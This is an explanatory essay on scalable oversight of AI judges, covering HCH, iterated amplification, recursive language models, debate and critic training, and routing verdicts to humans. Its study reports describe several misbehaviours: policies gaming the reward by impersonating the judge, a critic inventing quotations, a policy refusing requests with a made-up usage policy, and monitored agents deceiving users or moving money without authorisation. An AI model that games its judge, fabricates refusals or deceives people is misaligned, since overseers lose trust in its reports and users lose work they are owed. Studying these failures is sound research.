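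A single AI judge does all of this in one reading, and a verdict alone doesn't show how it weighed the sting against the savings. A rubric also divides the question, but its writer fixed the parts before any of them was answered. In the tree, finding that each lunch loses a dollar can prompt a new question about cheaper couriers.

### A billion days of thought

A reader asked Christiano what a limited tree could do if it had ten levels, and each person in it had one day to think and could put ten questions to the level below. The number of people is

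$$1 + 10 + 10^2 + \dots + 10^9 = \frac{10^{10}-1}{9} \approx 1.1 \text{ billion}$$

That makes 1.1 billion person-days, or about three million years of one person's thinking. Nine tenths of the work happens on the bottom level, where people have no help.

Christiano guessed that such a tree could do something roughly like "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if people could also pass on pointers to work too long to read or restate. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus and asked him to describe a typical day for people at different levels, but Christiano didn't answer.

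The disagreement is about whether understanding can be divided among many people. If learning calculus takes a month, thirty people with a day each can replace one student only if each can write down what they learned so that the next person can continue from there. This is a problem when an AI's output depends on ideas that no single person in the tree has time to learn. It isn't a problem for the founder's question, because she could do any part of it in a day. The overseer most needs an advantage over the agent when the ideas take too long for any one person to learn, and a tree of beginners may not provide that advantage, even if there are a billion of them.

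### Training a model to imitate the tree

*Iterated amplification* is a method for approximating the tree without employing a billion people. Christiano and colleagues write $X$ for the model and $H$ for the human expert. $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ is the two working together: $H$ divides a question into subquestions, $X$ answers them, and $H$ uses the answers to reply to the original question. Four processes run at once:

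1. $H$ answers some questions with $X$'s help, and the system records each subquestion, each answer from $X$ and each final reply.
2. A second model, $H'$, learns from these records to predict how $H$ divides questions and combines answers.
3. $H'$ takes $H$'s place and answers many more questions with $X$'s help.
4. $X$ learns to give those final replies directly, without any division.

At first $X$ answers at random, so $H$ can answer only questions that need no help. $X$ learns to answer these, which lets $H$ answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones for $X$. $X$ then learns to answer the harder questions too. Each round adds one level of division, and if all goes well $X$ ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of $H$.

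*Distillation* trains one model to give the slow team's answers quickly. It keeps the answers but discards the tree that produced them, so the model may reach its answers by quite different steps, which nobody can inspect afterwards. A distilled overseer is therefore as opaque as an ordinary AI judge, and differs from it in what it learned from.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial problems. In one, a rule shuffles 64 items, and the model must find where an item is after up to 63 shuffles. The position after 40 shuffles is easy to find by answering two smaller questions: where the item is after 20, and where an item starting there is after 20 more. The models learned almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers. They needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to divide a question, whereas training on correct answers took tens of millions of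 examples. But a short program played the part of $H$, so the experiments show that the loop can work when a good division exists, not whether people can divide real questions.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, notes that a model that imitates its own amplified version would become HCH if it had unlimited data, model size and training time. He adds that the model can fill in for the person some of the time, especially when it is confident, with effectively the same result. The difference between an AI judge and the tree therefore depends on whether the person keeps supplying decisions for the model to imitate, not simply on whether a model is at a node.

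### Can one model grow its own tree?

A judge that reasons in writing can also divide a question. It can work out the profit on each lunch, consider the founder's savings, and then compare the reviews. This helps with some faults. For example, the reasoning models that Pan and colleagues tested almost never broke an explicit rule about conflicting criteria. But the judge writes each step with all the earlier ones in view. If it praises the kind review's tone in its first paragraph, that praise is still in view when it checks the figures. And because one model writes every step, a false belief about courier prices can persist however long the model reasons.

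Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, give a model real subordinates to consult. Their system stores a long prompt in a programming environment and at first tells the main model little more than how long the prompt is and how it begins. The model writes code that cuts the text into pieces, calls a language model on each piece and stores the results. It repeats this until it has an answer. At depth 1 the calls go to an ordinary language model. At greater depths they go to models that can make further calls of their own. With GPT-5 in charge and the smaller GPT-5-mini taking the calls, the scores out of 100 were:

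| Task | GPT-5 alone | No calls | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a large body of code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Research across 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Labelling and counting nearly every entry | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| Comparing nearly every pair of entries | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |

On the first two tasks, most of the gain came from handling the text through code, before any recursion. Some of those prompts were too long for GPT-5 to read. Extra recursion depth made a large difference only when the model had to compare every pair of entries, a job that splits cleanly into thousands of small comparisons.

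All these tasks have answers that a researcher can check, and a language model does the work at every node. The founder's reviews would fit on a page, so if a judge misreads them, length isn't the reason. Recursive calls could stop the tone of a review from affecting the check on its figures. But they can't reveal how the founder weighs her savings against encouragement unless that information is already in the prompt or the model.

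| | HCH | Iterated amplification | Recursive language model | Single AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What sits at each node | A copy of the person | The person or an imitation, with the model answering subquestions | A language model | One language model |
| How questions divide | As the person chooses | As the person chooses, then as a model imitates | Through code the model writes | Not at all, or by a fixed rubric |
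| Where human input enters | At every node | In recorded decisions throughout training | In the prompt and the model's earlier training | In the written principles and the judge's earlier training |
| What training distils | Nothing, since HCH is only a definition | The final answers | Usually nothing | The verdicts |

Zhang and colleagues trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 records of a larger model's recursive runs, and its scores rose by a median of 28%. It mainly learned how to manage the text and make recursive calls, whereas $X$ in iterated amplification learns the answers.

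### When the division loses the question

Christiano and colleagues don't require that dividing a task among copies of an AI be efficient. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, their answers are still worth learning from. The copies can work one after another, and unlike a company's staff, they have no careers or rivalries to protect. Human organizations often outperform individuals even with those handicaps. Still, some judgments may be impossible to divide. Hubinger gives the example of a flash of insight. If hard problems need one and a tree of people can't reproduce it, the method fails on those problems.

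In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini split realistic questions into an average of about nine subtasks each and answer every subtask with a confidence rating. People had to answer the subtasks on which its confidence was below 0.8, about a fifth of the total, and could correct its other answers. GPT-5-mini then combined the subtask answers into a final answer. The researchers compared the results with those of unaided people on 122 questions about which the model had been least confident.

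| Task | Unaided people correct | Correct with divided questions |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up chains of facts | 45% | 55% |
| Questions about a long story | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Very hard academic questions | 0% | 18.2% |
| Graduate-level science | 50% | 8.3% |
| Spotting deception (three sets) | 17% to 100% | 0% in all three |

The sets are small, with at most ten conversations in each deception set, and the participants were not subject experts. But the transcripts explain the zeros. In one conversation, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click a malicious link while they discussed gardening. GPT-5-mini split the conversation into ten subtasks on topics like weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away. None was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, the only thing the researchers wanted to know. In another, an agent moved money to an unauthorized account, and the model produced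 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. It answered all of them confidently and sent none to a person.

A model that divided the founder's question this way might produce subquestions about the menu, the branding and the packaging. Every answer could be correct, and the kind review would still win the comparison.

In this experiment the model chose the subtasks, whereas in iterated amplification a person chooses them at first. A person who wants to know whether a tutor is deceiving a user is unlikely to start with a subtask about groundcover. The result is therefore evidence most strongly against letting a model divide the task. It also bears on the tree, because $H'$ takes over the dividing during training, and Christiano and colleagues expect a sophisticated $X$ to help choose subquestions eventually. Human trees have a weakness here too, because a well-meaning copy on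 a lower level who sees only a question about spreadsheet columns has no chance to object to the theft.

Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model to ask about the evaluation itself, such as whether an assistant's behaviour fits its stated goal. Another option is to show people the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted. Shi, Christ and colleagues followed up in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) by having the model state the objective and explain how each subtask serves it.

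### Consistent and wrong

HCH is a *fixed point*, meaning that applying its definition to it leaves it unchanged. A reader of Christiano's essay objected that there may be many fixed points, some of them bad. For example, the machine might give a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into repeating it. Every copy of Hugh would then give that answer, which would satisfy the definition.

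A small example shows when this can happen. Suppose each copy of the founder scores her plan by mixing her own reading of the evidence, $e$, with the machine's answer to the same question, $a$, which gets weight $c$. The tree is consistent if

$$a = (1-c)\,e + c\,a, \qquad \text{so} \qquad (1-c)(a-e) = 0$$

If the overseer gives the evidence any weight, the only solution is $a = e$. If every copy defers completely, $c = 1$ and any score is consistent.

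Christiano accepted the objection. If a chain of questions never reaches one that somebody answers without help, many solutions satisfy the definition, and he wouldn't count on a training method to find a good one on its own. Designers have to rule out the bad ones, for example by allowing only questions simpler than the one the person is working on. The simplest questions are then answered without help, and those answers determine everything above them. A language model that learns only from its own verdicts has no such bottom level, and its verdicts will be consistent with whatever standard it already uses.

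### Errors that compound

A wrong answer low in the tree can spoil every answer above it. In the shuffling experiment, the amplified system was slightly less accurate at each greater depth, because it needed several correct answers from the level below. The drop in accuracy can be much larger. If a question needs ten correct subanswers and each is right 99% of the time, with independent errors, the answer is right about 90% of the time, and adding another level reduces that to 37%.

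Repetition can stop the decline. If three copies answer each subquestion and the majority wins, a 99% chance of being right becomes 99.97%, and ten such answers are all correct 99.7% of the time. This works only if the copies make different mistakes. In Xu and colleagues' study, GPT-5-mini sometimes answered every part of a science question with at least 90% confidence, passed nothing to a person, and still got the final answer wrong. Combining the answers could not reveal the mistake, and three runs of the same model might well have all made it.

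The copies of one person share mistakes too, and Hubinger notes that the people in a tree could carry out a harmful policy by accident or on purpose. HCH's safety depends heavily on who these people are and how they answer.

### When each judge trains the next

Errors can also build up over time. Suppose each generation of AI judge trains the next, and the new judge's scores have a correlation of 0.95 with the old one's. If every generation's errors are independent of all the earlier ones, the correlations multiply:

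$$\rho_n = 0.95^n, \qquad \rho_{10} \approx 0.60$$

For normally distributed scores, two judges with correlation $\rho$ prefer the same one of two random responses with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$.

| Generations | Correlation with the original standard | Same choice as the original | Same choice as the previous judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 0.77 | 78% | 90% |
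| 10 | 0.60 | 70% | 90% |
| 20 | 0.36 | 62% | 90% |

The 0.95 figure is illustrative. Assuming independent errors is also optimistic, since successive models from one developer probably err in the same direction. If each generation adds the same error, the correlation with the original falls to about 0.23 after ten steps. By then, neighbouring generations agree almost perfectly, so a developer who compared each judge only with the previous one would see nothing wrong.

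Anthropic already uses Claude's rankings of responses to train later versions of Claude. Every generation is trained with the same written constitution, but each one's interpretation of it depends on the leanings it inherited. Iterated amplification stays closer to a person's judgment, because the person ($H$) must keep making new decisions so that the model imitating her ($H'$) can keep up with the changing answers of the model being trained ($X$). Her decisions keep the way questions are divided and answers combined close to what she would do, but they can't correct a subanswer that she has no means of checking. Hubinger would also have a person, with the current model's help, inspect each new training target for deception.

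The simplest safeguard is for the founder to keep her own considered verdicts on a set of reviews and score every generation of the judge against them. She can then see when a judge's verdicts differ from hers, even if it still agrees with its predecessor 90% of the time.

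## Does a critic or a debate make an AI judge harder to exploit?

The founder's verdicts can reveal that a new judge has drifted from its predecessors. But a judge that never changes can also get worse during training, because the policy's answers change. Developers usually keep the judge fixed while they train a policy against it, so if the judge rewards a mistake early in training, it keeps rewarding that mistake until training ends.

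### How reward rises while quality falls

Suppose the assistant's ordinary reviews deserve a score of 0.6, and the judge gives them 0.6. One draft in a thousand opens with a grave warning and a neat table of risks but contains nothing useful. It deserves 0, but the judge gives it 1. Under the formula for the best policy, training multiplies the odds of such a draft by $e^{(1-0.6)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes departures from the starting policy.

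| | Empty reviews | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| β = 0.1 | 5% | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| β = 0.05 | 75% | 0.90 | 0.15 |

A developer who checked the judge on 100 drafts before training would have had a 90% chance of seeing no empty ones and concluding that the judge was perfect.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) recorded a decline of this kind in *HRLAIF*, an early study of RLAIF. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model on comparisons labelled by ChatGPT. Reward rose steadily, while the average score on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming fell from 47.26 to 39.42 within 360 steps. Human evaluators compared the model's answers with the starting model's and marked whether each answer was satisfactory, which required it to be honest, harmless and useful.

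| Stage of training | Win rate against the starting model | Satisfactory answers |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 62.9% |
| Early | 51.5% | 62.5% |
| Middle | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| Late | 54.4% | 54.6% |

A developer who measured only win rates would have thought the model was improving until the middle of training. The winning answers were mostly more detailed versions of answers that were already acceptable, and the added detail brought more errors. ChatGPT rewarded detail because it often couldn't tell which answer was right. Its labels matched people's in 78% of pairs for open questions but only 48% for multiple-choice questions. When Li and colleagues gave it the standard answers, agreement on multiple-choice questions rose to 82%, and the model's benchmark average was still 47.31 after 360 steps. That average also fell with longer training, so better labels delayed the decline but didn't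 prevent it.

Most judges have several faults, and a policy won't exploit them all at once. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which fault a policy would exploit first. Their judges compared answers to maths problems with the correct answer, and some accepted a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as right. For each such pattern, the researchers calculated its *exposure*, the number of undeserved rewards to expect in one step of training:

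$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per step (256 in their experiments), $p$ is the share of responses that show the pattern, and $f$ is how often the judge wrongly accepts it. If 2% of reviews open with an empty warning and the judge wrongly accepts 60% of those, the exposure is about 3.1. A trick that the judge accepts 95% of the time but that appears in only 0.1% of reviews has an exposure of about 0.24.

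In all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, the pattern with the highest exposure came first, while the pattern the judge accepted most readily came first in only six. The policy almost never produced these patterns on its own, so the researchers had planted them in an earlier stage of training. The experiment supports their account of how exploitation begins, but it can't show how common exploitation is.

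High accuracy on ordinary answers gave a judge little protection from exploitation. The policy exploited the more accurate of two related judges (97.9% against 93.3%) in all three runs on hard problems, and the other in only one. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to block one loophole, and each time the policy exploited another.

Exploitation happened only on hard problems because of how the training method weights answers. As in the medical training by Ye and colleagues, the update depends on how each answer's reward compares with the rest of its group, here eight answers to the same problem. An accepted answer gets a weight of about 2.5 if it is the only one the judge accepts, but only 0.35 if the judge accepts seven. A trick therefore gets the most weight on problems the policy can't solve, which are likely to include those where a weak judge most needs help.

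### Would Arthur look for Hugh's errors?

Christiano hoped to avoid this problem by making Arthur's reasoning approval-directed too. Arthur would carry out a calculation only because Hugh would rate that step highly, and Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for reviews that fool him.

Training against an AI judge has no equivalent of this safeguard, because training itself searches for high-scoring responses. The policy writes hundreds of responses, and the update reinforces the ones that scored well. If the empty warning scores well, the policy will still drift toward it, even without any intent to deceive. Even in Christiano's design, Hugh can misjudge a step of reasoning as well as an action, so he may make the same errors when judging the steps unless he understands more than whatever proposes them.

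Byrnes connects approval-directed agents with an idea that Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, described in 2018. An agent that evaluates its plans by its current standard will generally give a low score to a plan to rewrite that standard. This removes the motive for tampering with the standard but leaves any mistakes already in it. An AI judge with fixed weights is similar, since the policy can't alter the judge but can still exploit its faults.

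The remaining option is to help the judge understand more. In HCH, the help comes from copies of the overseer. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, it comes from two AI systems that argue opposite sides before a judge who may know less than either. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. A *critique* is a single objection to an answer. In *consultancy*, one model argues for an answer unopposed.

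### Rewarding a critic for objections

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model through debate. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept fixed. They used competition-style maths problems and hid the correct answers from both models. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, as a new model might surpass an older one that supervises it.

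One model played both the generator and the critic. The generator wrote a solution, and the critic argued against it in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge then read everything and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If a share $r$ of the votes went to the generator, the generator earned $r$ and the critic earned $1-r$, so six votes out of eight gave them 0.75 and 0.25. Because the two rewards always add up to 1, the players can't both gain by agreeing to mislead the judge.

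A judge that accepts everything will be right whenever the generator is, so accuracy is a poor measure of judging. The researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) instead, which equals

$$\text{MCC} = (a_R - a_W)\,\sqrt{\frac{c\,(1-c)}{q\,(1-q)}}$$

Here $a_R$ is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and $a_W$ is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Of all the answers, a share $c$ are right, and the judge accepts a share $q$. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Suppose 70 of 100 reviews get the founder's costs right, and the assistant then learns to make its wrong reviews more convincing:

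| | Right reviews accepted | Wrong reviews accepted | Average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Late in training | 63 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.90 | 0 |

Reward has risen by a quarter with no increase in correct reviews, and the judge's verdicts no longer carry any information. The researchers defined reward hacking as falling MCC.

MCC fell steadily with plain RLAIF, in which the judge saw only the solution, but held up for much longer with a critic. The researchers also trained a policy on verified answers to estimate the best result they could expect.

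| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone (RLAIF) | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic (debate) | 74.7% |
| Verified answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between RLAIF and verified answers. The gain was small, since the whole gap was under five percentage points, and the comparison rests on three RLAIF runs, four debate runs and one run with verified answers. Accuracy under RLAIF peaked and then declined as training went on, while accuracy under debate stayed near its best. This difference matters more than the size of the gain, because a developer with no answer key can't see the peak and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

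The RLAIF policy used crude tricks, inserting comments that impersonated the judge or declared the problem flawed. About 90% of its solutions contained an impersonation when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's reports shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. In an experiment with a fifth of the data, skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics did. The researchers suggest that a policy may be able to reuse one trick on every question but has to solve each problem separately.

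### What the critic learned

The critic learned to point out steps that the generator had skipped, which persuaded the judge, and to quibble over the wording of the problem. Its usual instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, because it received no reward for conceding. Christiano's overseer was supposed to have assistants who answer as she would approve on reflection, whereas this critic makes useful objections only because they win votes.

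When the researchers set no word limit in their preliminary runs, the critic wrote increasingly long objections and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Word limits stopped this, but they may also leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle error. The researchers think a debater will exploit the judge by default unless designers restrict the debater. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, which the DeepMind paper discusses, the generator became more accurate while the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. Adding a critic can therefore protect the judge from the generator but allow the critic to exploit it.

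The researchers also weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its reply to under 50 words. This judge broke down quickly on its own and lasted longer with a critic. It lasted longest when the generator could also reply to the critique, and accuracy then nearly matched the normal judge's with a critique alone. The normal judge gained nothing from the generator's reply. The arguments were poor, with the critic inventing quotations and the generator answering in capital letters with accusations of its own. The judge still did better, which is encouraging, but nobody has explained why.

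Other ways of helping the judge failed. Showing it two solutions and asking for the better one, the format that Constitutional AI uses, led to faster reward hacking than scoring each solution alone. A critic that didn't train alongside the generator worked no better than having no critic. A critic rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether or not this favoured the generator, improved only slowly. The same model had learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it was worse at convincing the judge.

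### When does outside argument help a judge?

Three other studies from 2026 tested how argument affects a judge's accuracy, without training any model on the verdicts. They can show whether argument makes a judge more accurate, but not whether the improvement lasts once a policy optimizes against the judge.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the critic decide whether to agree with a proposed answer. They compared this setup with consultancy on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. They also read a sample of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem rather than summarized what it had been told.

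| Debater and judge | Gain from adding a critic (points) | Judge checks, without critic | Judge checks, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the top three pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the bottom two, the critic had little or no advantage, and the judge checked less with a critic than without one. Both conditions failed in the same pairs, so these five pairs can't show which matters more. The Qwen gain in the third row shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

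Where the critic helped, it cut the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. Accepting wrong answers is the error that matters most for training, because it rewards the policy for being wrong. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds added almost nothing. This matches DeepMind's result for its normal judge. For the founder's reviews, a critic who points out in one sentence that the kind review leaves out the courier may help as much as a long debate.

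Debaters who must defend a fixed position have a reason to be persuasive even when they are wrong. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tried cooperation instead. Two models that disagree about a question look for the claim on which their disagreement turns, and either may adopt the other's answer. The judge then reads the exchange. On 620 expert-level questions that one model had right and the other wrong, the weak judges scored as follows, averaged over the test conditions:

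| Help for the judge | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate explanations | 57.0% |
| Cooperation | 62.1% |

Cooperation clearly beat debate, but so did two explanations from models that never communicated with each other. A judge that always copied the stronger model of each pair would have scored 64.6%, though it would have needed to know which model was stronger. The judge also contributed very little under cooperation. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, then accepted their answer at least 99.5% of the time. When the models agreed on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge almost never corrected it.

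This also explains why, with one pair of models, cooperation beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but lost by about 3 points for stronger ones, which could make use of the opposing arguments. Cooperation assumes that the models are broadly honest. It would be risky as a source of reward, because two copies of one policy could earn approval by agreeing on whatever the judge favors. The constant-sum reward in DeepMind's experiment removes that incentive.

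People may make better use of debate than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between two statements, read an exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but did not change significantly after consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%). Random guessing would score 50%, so debate mainly brought people from below chance to somewhat above it, and part of its apparent advantage comes from the lower starting point.

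Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these judges already knew the facts, so debate had less to add. Carro and colleagues also gave some judges a false belief about the subject in advance. With such a belief, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% afterwards, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4% to 20%. So if a judge wrongly believes that couriers charge $3, a critic who quotes the real price may correct the judge or make it more confident in its error.

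### Questions with no answer key

All four studies of debate and cooperation used questions with right answers. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied tasks without them. They used a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality, trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, and then trained policies against the smaller judges. When the judges gave a score directly, reward rose while the strong model's scores fell, the usual sign of reward hacking. When the judges reasoned first, both rose, so by this measure the reward hacking had gone away.

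The researchers discovered only by reading the answers that a small Llama policy had learned to refuse the request, cite a made-up usage policy, and add a note assessing the refusal as appropriate. The trick also fooled the strong model and GPT-4.1, the judge on a public benchmark, where the policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons and ranked above much stronger models. An independent answer checker can grade a maths problem without being affected by persuasive writing, but here the judge used to measure the damage had the same weakness that the policy had learned to exploit.

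A critic might well have caught this one, since whether a usage policy exists is a question of fact. Questions of value usually contain facts of this kind, and there the results on checkable answers should carry over. But they contain something else too. Suppose the judge overlooks the courier and so gives the blunt review 0.7 for honesty and the kind one 0.8. For support it gives them 0.3 and 0.9. With weight $w$ on honesty and the rest on support, the blunt review's lead is

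$$-0.1w - 0.6(1-w) = 0.5w - 0.6$$

which is negative for every possible weight. A critic then points out the missing $6, and the honesty scores become 0.9 and 0.2, as in the earlier example. The lead is again $1.3w - 0.6$, so the blunt review wins if $w$ is above about 0.46. The critic has turned a certain mistake into a verdict that depends on how much the founder cares about honesty compared with encouragement, and nothing the critic can say about couriers will reveal that.

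Further argument may not help. A critic that earns $1-r$ has to object to whichever review it is shown. It can truthfully object that the kind review endangers her savings, or that the blunt one may end a plan she has worked on for a year. Neither claim refutes the other, so truth's supposed advantage over lies doesn't apply, and the judge must still decide how much weight to give each concern. The DeepMind researchers add that persuasive or flattering arguments may be much harder to tell from sound ones in such cases than in mathematics.

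Assistance therefore helps a stand-in more with advantage than with the other three tests, provided that the critic has knowledge the judge lacks and the judge checks the critic's claims. It can also improve resistance to exploitation, but the evidence comes from maths problems and tightly constrained critics. For reflection, the best evidence is that people revised mistaken beliefs about technical subjects after hearing both sides, which is quite different from revising what they want. None of these studies tested fidelity to a particular person's values.

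DeepMind's experiment could be adapted to test whether a critic helps only with facts. People like the founder would first spend an afternoon on a set of reviews and record which ones they approved of. Researchers would then train one policy with a critic and one without, hide those verdicts from both, and calculate MCC against the verdicts instead of an answer key. If the critic helps only with facts, MCC should stay high on reviews that contain errors and fall on those where honest people disagree about what matters.

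## Which cases should go from the AI judge to a human?

The founder could decide how to weigh honesty against encouragement, but she can't read every review the assistant writes during training, so somebody has to choose which ones she sees. *Routing* means deciding case by case whether an AI or a human judges. It helps when the AI judge makes most of its mistakes on cases where it shows uncertainty and people judge those cases better, but either condition can fail.

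### A pipeline with a blind spot

A basic routing pipeline has four steps:

1. The judge labels every pair of responses.
2. A signal, such as the judge's confidence, estimates how likely each label is to be right.
3. A threshold divides the pairs. Above it, the judge's label stands.
4. People label the remaining pairs, and their labels replace the judge's.

Suppose the AI judge labels 1,000 pairs. Its confidence is high on 800 of them, where 90% of its labels are correct, and lower on the other 200, where 55% are correct. People are correct on 75% of the pairs they receive.

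| | Pairs | Judge right | Right after routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge is sure | 800 | 720 | 720 |
| Judge is unsure | 200 | 110 | 150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 830 | 870 |

If a share $u$ of the cases goes to people, and $h$ and $j$ are the accuracy of people and of the judge on those cases, routing changes total accuracy by

$$u\,(h - j) = 0.2 \times (0.75 - 0.55) = 0.04$$

People therefore don't have to be more accurate than the judge overall. If they were right on 75% of all pairs, having them label everything would give only 750 correct labels, fewer than the judge produces alone.

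Nobody reviews the 80 pairs on which the judge is confident but wrong, and these make up most of the 130 remaining errors. If they share a systematic error, such as one about courier prices, the policy will learn it. Only checks on randomly chosen cases would reveal such errors, and those checks can also help correct the judge's results statistically.

### Signs that a verdict is unreliable

The easiest signal to get is the judge's stated confidence, but it can be nearly meaningless. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra predict the rolls of 500 three-sided dice from written descriptions. The model's average confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information and 0.4 when it mentioned only that the die was weighted, although the predictions were about equally far off in both cases.

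*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) compared three ways to measure the confidence of GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, when judging chatbot answers. The first was the model's stated confidence, and the second was the probability it gave to its chosen label. For the third, called *simulated annotators*, the researchers showed the model a few past choices by one human annotator and had it judge the new pair. They repeated this with examples from four other annotators and averaged the probabilities.

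| Signal | Average gap between confidence and agreement with people | Chance of ranking a right verdict above a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 21.5 points | 55% |
| Probability of the chosen label | 21.7 points | 64% |
| Simulated annotators | 9.5 points | 72% |

The last column matters most for routing, and a score of 50% there is no better than chance. Rescaling the confidence scores can close the gap in the middle column without making errors any easier to identify.

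Developers can also ask the judge the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer. This catches guesses but not mistakes the judge makes every time. Similarly, disagreement among several judges can't reveal an error they all share.

The fourth signal comes from a preference model trained on the judge's labels. If the judge marked the kind review as better but the preference model scores the blunt one higher, that label is inconsistent with the judge's other labels and worth a second look. But if the judge picked the kind review in every case like the founder's, the preference model would learn to score the kind review higher too, and the label would not be flagged.

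### How to set the threshold

A threshold that is too low lets through bad verdicts, and one that is too high sends people more cases than they can handle. Jung and colleagues showed how to choose one with a guarantee. If $c(x)$ is the judge's confidence on case $x$ and $\lambda$ is the threshold, they require

$$P\big(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid c(x) \ge \lambda\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the highest rate of disagreement the developer will accept. The method starts with a few hundred pairs that people have labelled. It tries a very high threshold first, then lowers it step by step. At each step it counts the pairs the judge would decide, $n$, and the disagreements among them, $k$, and works out the highest true rate that is still plausible:

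$$R^+ = \sup\{R : P(\mathrm{Bin}(n,R) \le k) \ge \delta\}$$

Here $\mathrm{Bin}(n,R)$ is the number of disagreements in $n$ cases if the true disagreement rate is $R$, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. The developer keeps the lowest threshold reached before $R^+$ rises above $\alpha$.

Suppose $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both 10%. At a high threshold, the judge decides 200 pairs, and people disagree with 12 of its verdicts, or 6%. $R^+$ is about 8.8%, so the threshold passes. At the next lower threshold, the judge decides 300 pairs, and people disagree with 27 verdicts, or 9%. Although that is below 10%, $R^+$ is about 11.5%, so the developer goes back to the previous threshold.

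This caution helped in tests on real conversations from Chatbot Arena. Jung and colleagues aimed for 85% agreement with people and repeated the experiment 1,000 times with different calibration pairs. Their method reached the target in 91.0% of runs, compared with 54.4% for using GPT-4 and trusting the observed agreement rate.

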